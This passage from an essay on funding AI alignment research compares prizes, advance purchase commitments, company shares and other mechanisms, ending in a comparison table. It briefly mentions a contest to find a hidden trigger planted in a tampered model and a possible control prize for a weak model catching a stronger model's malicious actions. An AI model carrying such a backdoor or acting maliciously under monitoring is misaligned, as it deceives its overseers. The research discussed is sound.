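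The Survival and Flourishing Fund already has a similar scheme, called speculation grants. Donors would get back no more than they gave, so nobody could profit from a harmful gamble. But the rule would reward people for guessing what the larger funder likes.

### Prizes

Prizes pay for results without involving investors. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes prizes that the Alignment Research Center offered in early 2022 for ways to make a model honestly report what it knows, a problem the center called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Entrants proposed training methods, and the judges looked for cases in which each would fail.

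The Alignment Research Center's prize contest received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Several entries gave the organisers new ideas, but most explored approaches they had already considered. The organisers also admitted that they had judged the two halves of the contest by different standards. The prize drew many people into a hard problem, but they duplicated a lot of thinking.

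The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, had a more measurable target. Entrants looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and the organisers tested the entries on several model families, including some they had held back. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports 99 submissions and 11 prizes.

All 11 awards in the Inverse Scaling Prize were third prizes. According to *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, the organisers found no problem serious enough for the grand prize. One reader noticed that the correct answer in a winning logic test always seemed to be "yes", so a model could pass without reasoning. People still had to judge the importance of entries that qualified on a numerical test.

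Prizes also need entrants. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds. A LessWrong page lists lack of prestige and the organisers' limited time among the prize's problems. Austin Chen believes that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants and overestimate the importance of a large prize pool.

*AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) considers which work suits prizes. A good example is a recent $50,000 contest by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to find the hidden trigger in a model the organisers had tampered with. The organisers already knew the answer, so they could check entries easily. OscarD thought AI control might also work, for instance with a prize for a weak model that reliably catches a stronger one's malicious actions on a fixed computing budget. For alignment research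 in general, OscarD doubted that anyone could describe a solution precisely enough for a prize.

OscarD also argued that AI investors should like prizes because they could more than double their money by keeping it invested until they pay. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, argues that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

### Advance purchase commitments

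Under an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to help buy a product on agreed terms if someone develops it. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviews the best-known case, in which donors had committed $1.5 billion about ten years earlier towards pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. Companies developed three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

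That is about $2,100 per life if all the lives saved are attributed to the commitment, but some of these children would probably have received a vaccine without it. The Unjournal's *Unjournal Evals*, which reports independent reviews of the work, calls for robustness checks on the estimates.

Once a company has spent its money on development, a buyer can push the price down. An advance market commitment solves this problem, which retroactive funders also face. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models the problem and finds that the best terms depend strongly on how far development has progressed.

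A funder could use the same idea for the tool project by promising $900 for each research group, up to 100, that is using the tool after a year. If a working tool attracts all 100 groups, the expected payment is $72,000, and investors who want a 20% return would advance $60,000, which covers the $50,000 cost. If only 30 groups use it, the funder pays $27,000. The funder needs no panel to set the price, but it would have to check that the groups really use the tool.

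The theory project has no such unit to count. Manifund's example of a purchase agreement in the field, $10,000 for three long essays, is much smaller than the vaccine commitment and easier to specify.

### Shares in safety companies

Austin Chen's alternative to certificates is shares in ordinary companies, an approach already in use. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a donor-backed fund, has invested $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and lent $400,000 to Ink & Switch. Manifund's general policy is to return any proceeds to the regrantor's account, so the regrantor can fund something else.

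Shares, however, pay out according to profit rather than public benefit. A company that tests models or sells monitoring software has customers, so its profits are some evidence of its usefulness. If the theory project were a company, its shares would be worthless even if the theorem were worth $3 million to everyone else. Its founders could sell the result to a philanthropist, as Manifund suggests, but then the share price would again depend on one funder's judgement and promise to pay.

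Companies also have reasons to keep useful methods secret, and those that sell to AI developers may hesitate to criticise them.

### Comparing the mechanisms

Assuming a 20% yearly return for investors and 5% on the funder's reserves, the theory project showed that investors in a five-year project have to succeed almost twice as often as the funder to cover their profit. Investors in a one-year project have to succeed only about 14% more often. No trial has shown that investors can do either, but the second is much more plausible.

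Even for short projects, regranting is a strong alternative to certificates, because it uses the same scattered knowledge without paying anyone a return. Certificates have an advantage when grantmakers and regrantors have all turned a project down and someone is willing to risk their own money on it.

Table entries marked "theory" rest on argument or arithmetic. The evidence from Optimism, Gitcoin and the Sovereign Tech Fund is about funding software, and the certificate trials funded little or no alignment research.

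| Mechanism | Counterfactual value | Scattered knowledge | Resistance to manipulation | Cost of running it | Avoiding harm | Alignment work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retroactive funding | Unclear: Optimism had no random comparison | Mixed: Optimism's voters favoured visible work | Weak: small votes cut awards | High: median voter spent 16 hours on round 3 | Needs a funder who refuses reckless work (theory) | Tools, datasets and attacks that others can check within about a year |
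| Impact certificates | Doubtful: some projects went ahead without investors | Unproven: investors lost at least 19% in 2023 | Untested: stakes were tiny | High: five judges for 18 small projects | Weak: harmful gambles can fetch high prices (theory) | The same work, when teams need money first |
| Quadratic funding | Unmeasured | Good on what users like, poor on hidden infrastructure (Gitcoin) | Weak: Gitcoin flagged 16,073 accounts in one round | Moderate: identity checks and reviews | Partial: a lone optimist attracts no match (theory) | Shared tools with many users |
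| Donor scores | Unmeasured | Unproven: GiveWiki mostly followed large funders | Weak: early gifts to everything would score well (theory) | High: about 78 results to identify a skilled donor (theory) | Weak: GiveWiki's ratings could not go below zero | Choosing regrantors, if based on many forecasts |
| Expert grants | Some: more activity in Domenech Burin's study | Limited by staff time and contacts | Fairly strong: reviewers can question applicants (theory) | Low per dollar, but grantmakers are scarce | Fairly good: someone must expect a benefit (theory) | Theory, large teams and long projects |
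| Regranting | Promising: Timaeus says it started months earlier | Strong: many small grants through personal contacts | Mixed: conflicts of interest, but public reasons | Low: regrantors have other jobs | Mixed: one optimist is enough (theory) | First grants to new people and groups |
| Prizes | Mixed: most ELK ideas were already familiar | Good: ELK drew 197 proposals | Depends on how clear the test is | High for judges and losing entrants | Depends on the target (theory) | Problems with a known answer or a clear test |
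| Advance purchase commitments | Promising for vaccines, untested here | Good on how to meet a target, not on choosing one (theory) | Depends on counting real use (theory) | High to design, low to judge (theory) | Depends on the target (theory) | Tools that a funder can specify in advance |
| Shares in companies | Unmeasured | Good where customers know what they need (theory) | Fairly strong: settled company law (theory) | Low: standard contracts (theory) | Weak: shareholders risk only their stake (theory) | Testing, auditing and monitoring services |
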